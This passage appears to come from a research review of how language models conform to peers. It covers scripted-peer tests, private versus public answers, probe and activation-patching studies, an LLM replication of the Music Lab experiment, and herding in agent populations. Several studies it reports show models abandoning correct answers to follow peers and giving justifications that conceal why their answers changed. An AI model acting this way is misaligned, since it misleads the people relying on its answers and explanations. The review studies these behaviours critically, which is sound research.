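| Mistral 7B | −0.57 | −0.97 | +0.28 | −1.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 | +0.03 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| All four | −0.39 | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.45 |

On average, confidence fell slightly more when the peers were unanimous than when they were mixed. Qu and colleagues suggest that agreement among peers can change a model's answer without making the model more certain of it. But the pattern is weak. For harmful revisions the difference is 0.07 of a point, and for beneficial ones it comes entirely from Mistral, since the other three models lost less confidence under unanimous peers. The two averages also cover different revisions. Unanimous wrong peers overturned four times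 as many right answers as mixed peers did, probably including many in which the models had been highly confident, so their confidence could fall further.

The two findings are compatible. One is about a level of confidence and the other about a change in it, so a model whose rating drops from 9 to 8.5 is still confident. The first is also based on how likely the model is to write the letter C, and the second on the number it writes after the letter. A model can be almost certain to write C and then write 7. The questions are unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies used the same pool of 2,500. Hu and Qu's six models also include all four in the table. Hu and Qu asked for a rating from 1 to 10 but left it out of their analysis, so it should be possible to compare the two measures on the same answers.

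Neither measure settles whether the model's belief changed. A model would give the new answer a high probability whether it was persuaded or following orders. In a control experiment in *Silent Dissent*, a coordinator told the models to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed, and they complied almost every time. Hu and Qu also report that rescaling the models' scores with a different temperature never restored the original answer. They take this as a sign that the change lies in the ranking of the answers rather than in poor calibration. But this result was guaranteed, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

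The ratings carry some information. In one of Qu and colleagues' experiments, peers with titles backed the model's correct answer and untitled peers opposed it. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five out of six, the average loss of confidence shrank from 0.59 points to 0.04. But a small loss of confidence after a revision fits almost any account of why the answer changed. In the Bayesian example earlier, a model that was 70% sure of A really did change its belief when two peers chose B, and it ended up 69% sure of B. Someone who gave in reluctantly might report the same loss. Qu and colleagues also warn against reading the ratings as calibrated probabilities.

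### Other wordings and related questions

A belief usually has consequences for other questions. If the model believes that Mars circles the sun fastest, it should also say that a year on Mars is shorter than a year on Mercury. Hu and Qu did not ask the model what followed from its revised answer. They reworded the pushed lines and hid the options, but each version was a separate test with its own first answer.

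Most benchmarks could easily add this kind of follow-up question, and researchers would learn more from a failure than from a success. A model that answers Mars and then says Mercury has the shorter year has probably done little more than repeat the peers' answer. A model that answers both questions consistently has at least used the new answer in its reasoning, but it could do the same with a premise it had accepted only for the sake of argument.

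### Asking again in private

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares what models tell a group with what they answer in private. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and one or three of them were instructed to argue for a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other copies the same question in a separate call that the group never saw. They did this with six models and 143 questions.

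With three agents arguing for the false answer, the others gave it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. This is the opposite of public compliance. Agents who gave the true answer in private endorsed the false one in public in only 2.3% of their turns. The frequent changes in private answers matter more here than the gap, which is less surprising given that agents did not have to state an answer in the chat and many messages hedged or changed the subject.

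Huang and colleagues had told the agents to answer the private question using both their own knowledge and the discussion, so a false answer might only have summarised what the group had said. To check, they went back to the saved transcripts and asked the agents which answer they themselves believed. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference, so the agents weren't just staying consistent with what they had said. In 13.7% of cases, an agent gave the true answer as its own but reported that the group had settled on the false one, so agents could tell the two apart.

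This is good evidence against the idea that the agents gave false answers only to please the others. Nobody would see their answers, as in Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous condition, but the last five rounds of discussion were still in the prompt. An agent would keep its false answer whether it treated the group's messages as evidence or copied them.

A useful test would delete the peers' messages but keep something the model produced itself, such as its revised answer. Deleting the whole discussion would not help, because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters. Without the transcript, the model would answer as it did before the discussion, when only 0.2% of the private answers were false. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a model the question and its own previous answer, leaves out the group's answers, and asks for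 a private best estimate. In the paper's discussion rounds, the model gives a private and a public answer in the same reply, which makes disagreements between them easy to count but also suggests to the model that they may differ.

A model may keep a revised answer after the peers are gone even if they never persuaded it. Kumaran and colleagues found that models treat their own visible answers as new evidence. An experimenter could control for this by showing the model a wrong answer that it never gave, labelled as its own. If the model kept that answer as often as it kept its revised answers, persistence would be weak evidence that the peers had persuaded it.

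### Reading a model's internal states

*Silent Dissent* checks whether a premise of the model's original answer can still be found in its internal activity after peers disagree with it. The questions take two steps. To name the country where Mozart was born, for example, a model might first recall Salzburg and then Austria. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong country, and nobody mentions Salzburg. As the model begins its second answer, the researchers use a technique called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal activity into the words it is close to producing. They then check whether the premise is among the top 100 candidates in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. The scores below are how often the premise makes the top 100 minus how often an unrelated place does, in cases where the model gave in.

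| Model | Gave in to three peers | Premise score, first answer in view | Premise score, first answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the first answer was hidden, all four models still represented the premise of the right answer while stating the wrong one, so they hadn't simply read the premise back from their earlier reply. This doesn't establish that they still believed the right answer, because a model that had accepted the peers' answer might still recall Salzburg to understand a question about Mozart's birthplace. In the same study, the models that gave in also represented a place associated with the *peers'* answer more often, on average, than the unrelated place.

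A stronger test is whether the premise can still produce the original answer. The researchers strengthened the model's representation of the premise and checked whether the answer changed back. In the smaller Qwen model, it did in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated place. In the larger one, the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The two Qwen models therefore look most like Asch's subjects who complied without being convinced, though the researchers chose the strength after seeing which worked best.

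A low score doesn't show that a model was persuaded. When the coordinator dictated the answer, the premise score fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and to 0.04 or less in the others, although nobody had given the models a reason to change their beliefs. An earlier method that tried to read the answer letter instead of a premise never ranked the model's own choice first in 1,000 cases where the coordinator had dictated a different letter.

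Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, did read the answer letter, and their results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the correct letter from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B when it answered alone. Three other models then argued for a wrong answer, and a line after their arguments stated that all three agreed. The probe's accuracy on the final layer fell to 18.75%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It fell to 1.5% when the same arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier messages.

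As more answers flipped, the probe's accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, from 88.5% in a condition where 10.25% of answers flipped to 1.5% in one where 97.75% did. But the probe may have learned to detect the letter the model was about to write rather than the correct letter, so this drop doesn't show that the model's knowledge changed. The researchers had kept only questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8, so the two letters were always the same during training. Training the probe partly on cases where the model writes a wrong letter would separate them.

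Kumarappan and Mujoo also copied the model's internal activity from a run without peers into a run with peers, one layer at a time. Copying it at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, while copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the correct answer had lost. The peers' text therefore takes effect between layers 14 and 18 of the model's 32. Persuasion and compliance could both happen there, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

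Probes can also detect something other than the concept they are named after. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) applied probes for emotional and moral concepts to models in a debate. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels so that the probes could not learn the concepts, the probes still separated moral questions from factual ones, in some cases almost perfectly, because the models' internal activity differed by topic. A probe for belief would need the same shuffled-label control.

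### Votes that others will see

Bito and colleagues specify a private belief in the prompt rather than looking for one, and vary the social situation around it. In their fruit task, the target model is one of 20 people at a meeting voting on which fruit to display. The prompt states that the model's "current private preference" is, say, an apple, and that it has informally asked a few others, who all prefer a banana. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the peers' fruit, averaged over prompts in which the two fruits swap roles.

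The peers' opinions stay the same within each comparison, and only a short description changes:

- *Named vote*: the other members will see the model's name and vote, or the ballot is secret.
- *Evaluation*: the named vote "will be used in your performance review", or it will not.
- *Continued relationship*: the peers are regular teammates who will keep working with the model, or temporary collaborators it won't meet again.
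- *Informed peers*: the peers have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, or they haven't.

The first three are meant to raise normative influence, and the fourth is meant to raise informational influence. The table shows which models voted with their peers more often under the first version of each description.

| Model | Named vote | Evaluation | Continued relationship | Informed peers |
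| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | No | No | No |

GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named vote but reacted strongly to the performance review. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its peers every time in a named vote, so a continued relationship could not raise its rate of conformity. If that rate was 100% before anyone mentioned a review, the difference evaluation made must come from the sentence ruling a review out, which lowered the rate.

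Two other manipulations changed the standing of a single speaker. In one, the prompt included a history in which the group had twice adopted that speaker's proposals, and four of the six models then followed the speaker more often than they followed someone not mentioned in the history. In the other, a new speaker wore the same colour of shirt as the influential one. This raised conformity in three models, lowered it in one and had no effect in the other two, which never followed the new speaker.

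The differences between conditions are fairly convincing because the prompts are so similar, but 120 runs per condition is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five of the models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where repeating a prompt mostly produces the same answer. The continued relationship is also not a purely normative influence, since people who have worked with someone before may have reason to trust that person's judgment.

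Bito and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of influence differ inside the model, using only Llama 3.1 70B. For both the named vote and the informed peers, they recorded the model's internal activity just before its answer, with and without the condition, and took the difference. They then compared the directions of the two differences at each layer. The directions were unrelated or opposed up to about layer 25 and quickly became more alike in the last five layers, which the researchers attribute to the shared task of producing a vote. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have separate mechanisms that lead to the same behaviour.

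The comparison can't support that conclusion yet. One difference comes from a sentence about ballots and the other from a sentence about wall colour, so the model's activity would differ even if neither sentence affected its vote. A second sentence about informed peers, with different content, would help. If the model's activity differed as much between the two informational sentences as between the informational and normative ones, the result would reflect the topics of the sentences. The researchers could also keep the description the same and compare trials in which the model conformed with trials in which it didn't.

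### Social motive or instruction

The sentence about the performance review doesn't tell the model to agree with anyone, so the model has to supply the idea that agreement looks good in a review. It could act on that idea without wanting approval. It may be playing the part of an employee under review, having learned from human writing that such employees avoid dissent. It may also take the sentence as a hint, since someone who mentions a review just before a vote presumably expects it to matter.

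An experimenter could separate some of these possibilities by telling the model that the reviewer prefers apples when its peers have chosen bananas. If the model still moved towards its peers, it would have a fixed association between evaluation and agreement. If it moved towards apples, it would be responding to what the reviewer wants, but it could be either seeking approval or taking the preference as a hint, and it's hard to see how votes alone could show which.

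Explicit instructions to get along account for part of the conformity in some tests. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) had groups of 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a ban on petrol leaf blowers. The prompt gave 16 of them a private objection, told them that others seemed to support the policy, and asked them to fit in. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these agents didn't oppose the policy in public. Removing both the remark about others' support and the request to fit in lowered the average from 85% to 72%. The effect varied by model. The rate fell from 92% to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed for Kimi-K2.7, and rose from 79% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

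YS goes too far in concluding that conformity emerges from the interaction and not from instructions, because the shortened prompt still described the policy's backers in terms designed to make dissent socially risky. The score also counts neutral statements as conforming. The objection to the leaf blower ban begins by calling the ban's goal understandable, so an agent could express that objection honestly and still be rated neutral. However, a check against human judgments suggested that the scoring underestimates conformity by about 12 points.

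In both experiments, the prompt supplies the private view. YS asked the agents for their true opinion before the discussion, which mainly confirmed that they could repeat the view they had been given. Such tests can show that a model publicly states a different view from the one it was assigned, but not that it gave up or secretly kept a belief of its own.

### How models explain their revisions

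Models rarely mention the text that changed their answer. When the added lines had no source, only 1.4% of the justifications that Hu and Qu collected mentioned having reconsidered, and nearly all the rest discussed only the content of the question. Even when a panel of experts had pushed the answer, 76.4% of the justifications discussed only the content.

These explanations are poor evidence of why the answers changed. When simply asked again, the same models changed only about a tenth of their right answers, so most of the revisions would not have happened without the added lines. The models also gave these justifications after the new answer was already in the conversation, and a request to justify an answer prompts reasons for it rather than an account of what changed. When Weng and colleagues asked directly why an answer had changed, Llama 3 70B often cited the others. An argument from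 content therefore doesn't show whether a model was persuaded or was finding reasons for whatever answer it had just given.

In some replies, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct line and then overrode it to follow the group. These replies support compliance more directly, because the model evidently still had the right answer available. Bose cautions that such a reply is an explanation the model generated and doesn't show the mechanism behind its choice. The prompt had also named Asch's conformity experiment, and a model playing the part of a subject would have good reason to write down the right answer before giving the wrong one.

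## Scripted peers or populations of models that see each other's choices

In most of the tests described so far, the peers are scripted and the trial ends when the target model replies. Researchers disagree about whether such a test can measure herding or whether measuring it requires a population of models in which each choice becomes part of what the next model sees.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* argues for using scripted peers. If the seven peers were live models, their answers would depend on their own accuracy, on random sampling and on who had answered before them, so two target models would rarely face the same pressure. A script holds all of this constant. The paper adds that scripting loses little, because a model receives other agents' answers as text in its prompt either way, and a line such as "Participant 3: C" is identical whether a model or an experimenter wrote it.

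This is right for a single decision, but it doesn't tell us which prompts a live group would produce. Seven live peers might almost never agree on the same wrong answer to an easy question, or they might often do so if they are copies of one model that tend to make the same mistakes. In a live group, the target model's answer also reaches whoever answers next, so a small early error can grow. The paper accepts that its design measures how a model responds to a fixed social environment and can't show what happens when the peers also influence each other.

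In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue instead that individual susceptibility doesn't necessarily produce a cascade. They say a cascade needs a feedback loop and may correct itself if the members' own preferences are strong enough. On this view, a conformity rate measures one ingredient of herding. To measure the rest, they recreated a well-known experiment originally run on people.

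### The Music Lab experiment

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment in 2006. It addressed a puzzle described in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*: people generally consider hit songs, books and films better than flops, yet experts can't predict the hits. One possible explanation is that success depends partly on who happens to choose first.

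About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so any large difference between them had to come from the order of events within each world.

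The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order. In the second version, the influence worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Visible download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict in both versions, and the effect was stronger with the ranked list. A song could become a hit in one world and not in another. But good songs tended to recover over time. In a 2022 reanalysis, Arnout van de Rijt found that later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had.

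Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, used the same data to separate the choice of which songs to listen to from the choice of whether to download a song after hearing it. They concluded that the counts affected only the first choice. Visitors used popularity to decide which songs were worth their time, then relied on their own opinion of a song to decide whether to download it. This is closer to informational than to normative influence.

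### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi and colleagues used 13 models, five of which reason before they answer. They generated 48 new songs with a music program so that neither the songs nor their reputation could have appeared in any model's training data. They presented the songs as titles and lyrics, without audio.

Each agent is a fresh copy of the model with a short persona, consisting of an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It sees all 48 titles and picks four. It then reads the lyrics of those four and decides whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation adds one to that song's count before the next agent acts. The conditions differ in what the agents see:

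- *Independent*: no counts, and titles in random order. There is one such world for each model, with 1,440 agents.
- *Weak influence*: the current counts, with titles in random order. There are eight worlds of 720 agents each.
- *Strong influence*: the current counts, with the most recommended titles first and a sentence explaining this order. There are again eight worlds of 720 agents.

In total, there are 17 worlds and 12,960 agents per model. Each agent acts only once, under one condition, so the experiment can't compare the same agent's choices with and without peers. It uses the independent world as the baseline instead, which can show that a population's choices changed but not which agents would have chosen differently.

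The first measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares a song's share of all recommendations in an influence world, *pᵢ*, with its share in the independent world, *qᵢ*:

*D* = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

The first measure is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song so that no share is zero. The second measure is *unpredictability*, the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds. An example with three songs and two influence worlds shows how the two measures differ.

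| | Song A | Song B | Song C | Divergence from independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent world | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Influence world 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Influence world 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.09 |

The average divergence is 0.21. Between the two influence worlds, the shares of A and B each differ by 50 points and the share of C doesn't differ, so unpredictability is 0.33. If both influence worlds had instead ended at 80%, 15% and 5%, the divergence would be almost the same, at 0.20, but unpredictability would be zero, because the counts would have made the favourite more popular by the same amount in both worlds. Only high unpredictability indicates that the outcome depended on chance early choices.

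The third measure tests for self-correction. It splits a world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and computes the rank correlation between the songs' order in each half and their order in the independent world. Suppose that in world 1, A, B and C had shares of 5%, 80% and 15% in the first half, and 35%, 60% and 5% in the second. The correlation rises from −0.5 to 0.5, which counts as self-correction even though B is still well ahead.

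### What the model populations did

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices in both influence conditions. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level when influence was strong, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

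The ninefold gap probably overstates the difference in herding. Even when no counts were shown, the models' recommendations were much more concentrated than people's downloads. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when all songs are equally popular and approaches one when a single song gets every choice, was 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people. Many songs therefore had a tiny share of the models' recommendations without counts, and the divergence formula gives such songs a lot of weight if their share grows when counts are shown. A song whose share rises from 2% to 10% adds 0.16 to the divergence, while one that rises from 0.2% to 10% adds 0.39.

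Unpredictability isn't divided by a small share in this way, and the gap between models and people is smaller on that measure. Reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and the other models were a little over twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, though, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly less unpredictable than people. The counts still have a large effect in absolute terms. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, and under strong influence a song's share typically differed by 2.4 percentage points between two worlds running the same model. Without counts, the difference between two groups of the same size was about 0.3 points.

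Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's success: its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents in the same influence world. The table shows the correlations for people and five of the models.

| Population | Weak influence, independent shares | Weak influence, first 30 agents | Strong influence, independent shares | Strong influence, first 30 agents |
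| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.349 | 0.925 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In Gemma 3 4B's ranked worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the outcome, and the other 690 copied their ranking. The choices of GPT-5's early agents also predicted the outcome well, but those agents mostly favoured the songs that its independent agents liked, so following them did little harm.

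People corrected themselves in 15 of their 16 influence worlds. The rank correlation with independent choices rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, with an average change close to zero under strong influence. This may partly mean that a model like GPT-5 had little to correct, but for Gemma 3 4B it means that a poor early ranking lasted for the whole run. Hashemi and colleagues add that the models might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

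Models that scored higher on a general index of ability diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The index and reasoning tend to rise together in this sample, so the comparison doesn't show which of them matters. The sample also doesn't include the newest models, which the trend suggests would herd less on this task.

The comparison with people is rough, as the researchers stress. The models read lyrics instead of listening to music, recommended songs to others instead of downloading them for themselves, and had to pick exactly four songs, while people could listen to as many as they liked. The last difference matters, because letting each agent pick 12 songs lowered the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. The limit of four strengthens the effect of popularity, since a song that nobody picks can't be recommended,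 however good it is.

### Counts and list position

In the weak-influence worlds, all the divergence comes from the counts beside the titles. Each agent saw the titles in a new random order, so a habit of choosing from the top of the list couldn't have favoured any particular song. Each title also appeared only once, whatever its count, so the divergence can't come from repeated text, which complicates other peer-influence tests.

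Putting popular songs first raised the models' divergence by about 65%. It more than tripled people's divergence, judging by how far the gap between people and models narrowed. The effect on people was probably larger because they rarely read a list of 48 titles to the end. In the independent condition, where the order was random, people strongly preferred the top of the list, whereas most models chose about evenly from all positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for the top.

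A preference for early positions therefore explains little of the extra effect in most models. These models may have responded to the sentence announcing the ranking, or found the highest counts more easily when they were grouped together. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the songs from least to most popular. A preference for early positions would then favour unpopular songs, which would distinguish it from a response to popularity. A ranked list with no counts would also show the effect of position by itself.

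It is also unclear whether the models, like the people in Krumme and colleagues' analysis, used popularity only to decide what to read. The models saw the counts again next to the lyrics, and the main measures combine both steps. Hiding the counts at the second step would separate the effects of popularity on each.

### Herding among simulated traders

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, measured herding among 32 agents that traded five real stocks through the 253 trading days of 2024. Each agent followed either a technical style, based on price and volume, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts. Every ten days, each agent learned how well both styles had done and how many agents used each one, and could then switch styles. Half the agents had a persona with a tendency to follow the crowd.

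The *herd-alignment score* is calculated only from the moments when an agent switches styles. It is the average, across all switches, of the share of agents who were using the style the agent moved to. If 20 of the 32 agents were using that style, the switch scores 0.63.

The researchers ran the simulation with four models and measured how often a randomly chosen agent with the herding persona outscored one without it, where 50% means no difference. The result was 68% for Qwen2.5 72B (*p* = 0.04) and 54% or 55% for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek. Traders that followed fixed rules from the finance literature reached 81%, so the score can detect herding.

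Even the Qwen result is weak, because the study ran 16 such tests, one for each of four traits in each of four models, and a *p*-value of 0.04 is not unusual among that many. The score also misses some herding. If 20 agents use one style and 12 the other, an agent that joins the majority and later leaves it averages about 0.5, however strongly the majority influenced its first switch. An agent that stays with the majority all year never switches, so it isn't counted in the score.

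The trading study also differs from the music study in that it tests whether a model acts out a herding persona. A low score may therefore mean that the model plays the part badly, not that it decides independently. The feedback is also limited. Agents influenced each other through counts of how many used each style, but they traded at historical prices that their orders couldn't move, so herding couldn't produce a bubble, its best-known result in markets.

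### Predicting a group from one agent

If single-trial scores predicted what a population does, the disagreement about scripted peers would matter much less. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* shows that prediction can work when the experimenter measures one agent against every possible majority. In its populations, an agent chosen at random sees everyone else's current opinion and chooses between two options, A and B. The researchers repeat this step many times. Let *m* be the share of agents who support A minus the share who support B. The chance that the agent chooses A closely follows

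*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

where *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and gives the curve its S shape.

When *β* is above 1 and *h* is small, a large population can get stuck with a majority for the option it would otherwise reject. The table applies the formula to two invented models, both with *β* = 2.

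| | Model with *h* = 0.2 | Model with *h* = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses B when everyone else chooses B | 96% | 94% |
| Chooses A when the others are evenly split | 69% | 77% |
| Large population that starts with 90% for B | Stays at about 94% for B | Moves to over 99% for A |

The usual test with a unanimous group would show almost no difference between these models, yet their populations end up on opposite sides. The first model's population gets stuck whenever more than about 72% of it starts with B. A test with scripted peers can reveal this only if it includes divided groups as well as unanimous ones.

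The researchers fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as freedom of speech against regulated speech. Populations of Gemma 3 27B could become trapped on more than 60% of the pairs, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on about 60% and those of GPT-5 mini on about 30%. To check the theory, the researchers started live populations with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours, using 20 pairs per model. The predicted boundary separated the populations that stayed on that side from those that switched back.

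The researchers also added scripted agents that never changed their opinion. In one case, 35 of these changed the opinion of a population of 50 Gemma agents, which kept the new opinion after the scripted agents were removed. On a question where the model had a stronger leaning, 225 scripted agents had no lasting effect. The paper calls a population that gets stuck this way misaligned, meaning only that it holds an opinion it wouldn't have reached from an even split. The unscripted agents never saw their own previous opinions. In other tests, hiding a model's earlier answer made some models much more compliant, so agents with a memory might be less likely to get stuck.

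In that study every agent sees all the others, but Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, placed 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B in networks where some agents follow a few accounts and others follow many. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The effect of a given fraction depended on how many accounts the agent followed. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

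A response curve that recorded both numbers predicted how the posts spread, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach half the network. A curve averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts did not predict the spread, and it underestimated how many initial sharers three of the four posts needed to take off. Baumann and Starnini note that the full curve's success is expected, because their agents have no memory and react only to the prompt. The result supports the claim that a model responds the same way to live and scripted peers, but it also shows that a scripted test has to cover many different prompts.

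A single-trial rate can also mislead because exposure is repeated. In these networks, an agent that declined to share a post had to decide again whenever another of its contacts shared it. If the chance of sharing were 10% at each decision, the chance of sharing within five decisions would be 41%.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found a case in which the simplest single-agent score wrongly predicted which groups would agree most. Agents held opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score was how far an agent moved when one neighbour's number changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved 0.43 points for each point of change, GPT-5.5 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.15. But when six agents discussed a question in words, agents in the GPT and Claude groups came close to agreement, while those in the DeepSeek groups stayed far apart. A second score, which measured how one agent responded to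 a group that argued in words, predicted convergence much better. Across 16 models, its correlation with the final spread of opinions was −0.70.

The format also differed between the two scores, along with the number of neighbours, because the first used bare numbers and the second used arguments. The format may matter more. When a single neighbour gave an argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell to 0.27, which was enough to reverse their order. So a single-agent test can predict a group's behaviour, but only if its prompts match what members of the group will read.

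Yang also ran a version of the no-source condition, using a number attributed to no one. It moved DeepSeek by 0.50 and Claude by 0.09, compared with 0.47 and 0.11 for a neighbour's opinion in the same test. Populations of these models could therefore converge without any agent responding to the others as a group.

Agreement in a population may not come from influence, since copies of one model tend to give similar answers. To check, Yang started groups from different average opinions. If the members influence each other, the final average should depend on the starting one. When asked what share of the Earth's surface is covered by water, groups of Qwen agents ended near the true figure of 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%, so their agreement came from the model's prior knowledge. DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended close to their starting averages. The independent world in the music experiment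 provides the same check.

Group size can also change the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had models play a simple coordination game in groups of many sizes. Interaction could strengthen a model's individual bias, override it or create a new one. The effect did not grow steadily with group size, so a result from a group of ten is weak evidence about a group of a thousand. Above a certain size, which depended on the model, the results matched a formula that ignores chance.

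### From the test to a deployed system

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, advise organisations that run several agents together. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They list conformity as one way such systems fail, because agents that reinforce each other's errors can look like independent reviewers who agree. They recommend testing in stages, from simulations to real use with gradually rising stakes, and comparing the evidence from each stage.

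Testing for peer influence could start with a scripted test that covers the group sizes, splits and formats the system will produce. This takes little compute, and each trial counts as a separate observation. In a population, agents in the same world share a history, so the 5,760 agents in one of the music study's influence conditions provide only eight independent outcomes.

The next stage could combine the two methods by scripting the start and leaving the rest to live agents. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment like this on people, in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a website one artificial vote. Comments given a positive vote attracted more positive votes than untouched ones. Readers also gave more negative votes to comments given a negative one, but they added enough positive votes to cancel the effect. With models,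 an experimenter could give a weak song or a wrong answer a small lead and record how many agents it takes for the lead to disappear. Every run would begin with the same error, which would make self-correction easier to compare between models.

Real systems also have different participants from all of these populations. Each music world contained copies of a single model, which share preferences and errors. A mixed group might correct itself more easily, because its members would be less likely to favour the same wrong option. It might also split by model family, since models give less weight to answers labelled as coming from another family. The agents in the music study could not talk to each other, remember earlier rounds or gain anything by agreeing, and Hashemi and colleagues expect that social pressure and incentives could make cascades worse.

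If a system needs only a combined judgment, its designers can avoid the feedback. *LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends that each agent commit to an answer before it sees any others, and that the system combine these answers before discussion starts. In the music study's independent worlds, two groups of 720 agents gave nearly the same shares every time, which suggests that the combined answer would be stable, although a mistake common to all the copies would be just as stable.

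## How to score a test and check its validity

Researchers who use the same questions, prompts and peers can still report different results, because they can score the same answers in several ways. Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right, then answers each one again after its peers have all given the same wrong answer. Of the 60 right answers, 36 stay the same, 18 change to the peers' answer and 6 change to another wrong answer. Of the 40 wrong answers, 24 change to the peers' answer and 16 stay the same, including 4 that already matched it.

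| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | (18 + 6 + 24) / 100 | 48% | How often does the answer change at all? |
| Harmful revision rate | (18 + 6) / 60 | 40% | How often does the model lose a right answer? |
| Conformity rate | 18 / 60 | 30% | How often does it swap a right answer for the peers' wrong one? |
| Rise in the share giving the pushed answer | (18 + 24 + 4) / 100 − 4 / 100 | 42 points | How far do its answers as a whole move towards the peers'? |

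The harmful revision rate matters most to someone who runs a panel of models, because losing a right answer does the same damage whichever wrong answer replaces it. The conformity rate is a better measure of movement towards the peers, since peers who all say C give the model no reason to switch to D. The flip rate mixes harmful changes with harmless ones, and half of the 48 flips here replaced one wrong answer with another. The rise in the pushed answer's share is the only one of the four measures that subtracts how often the model gave that answer without peers. Like the flip rate, it needs no answer key, so it also works for opinion questions.

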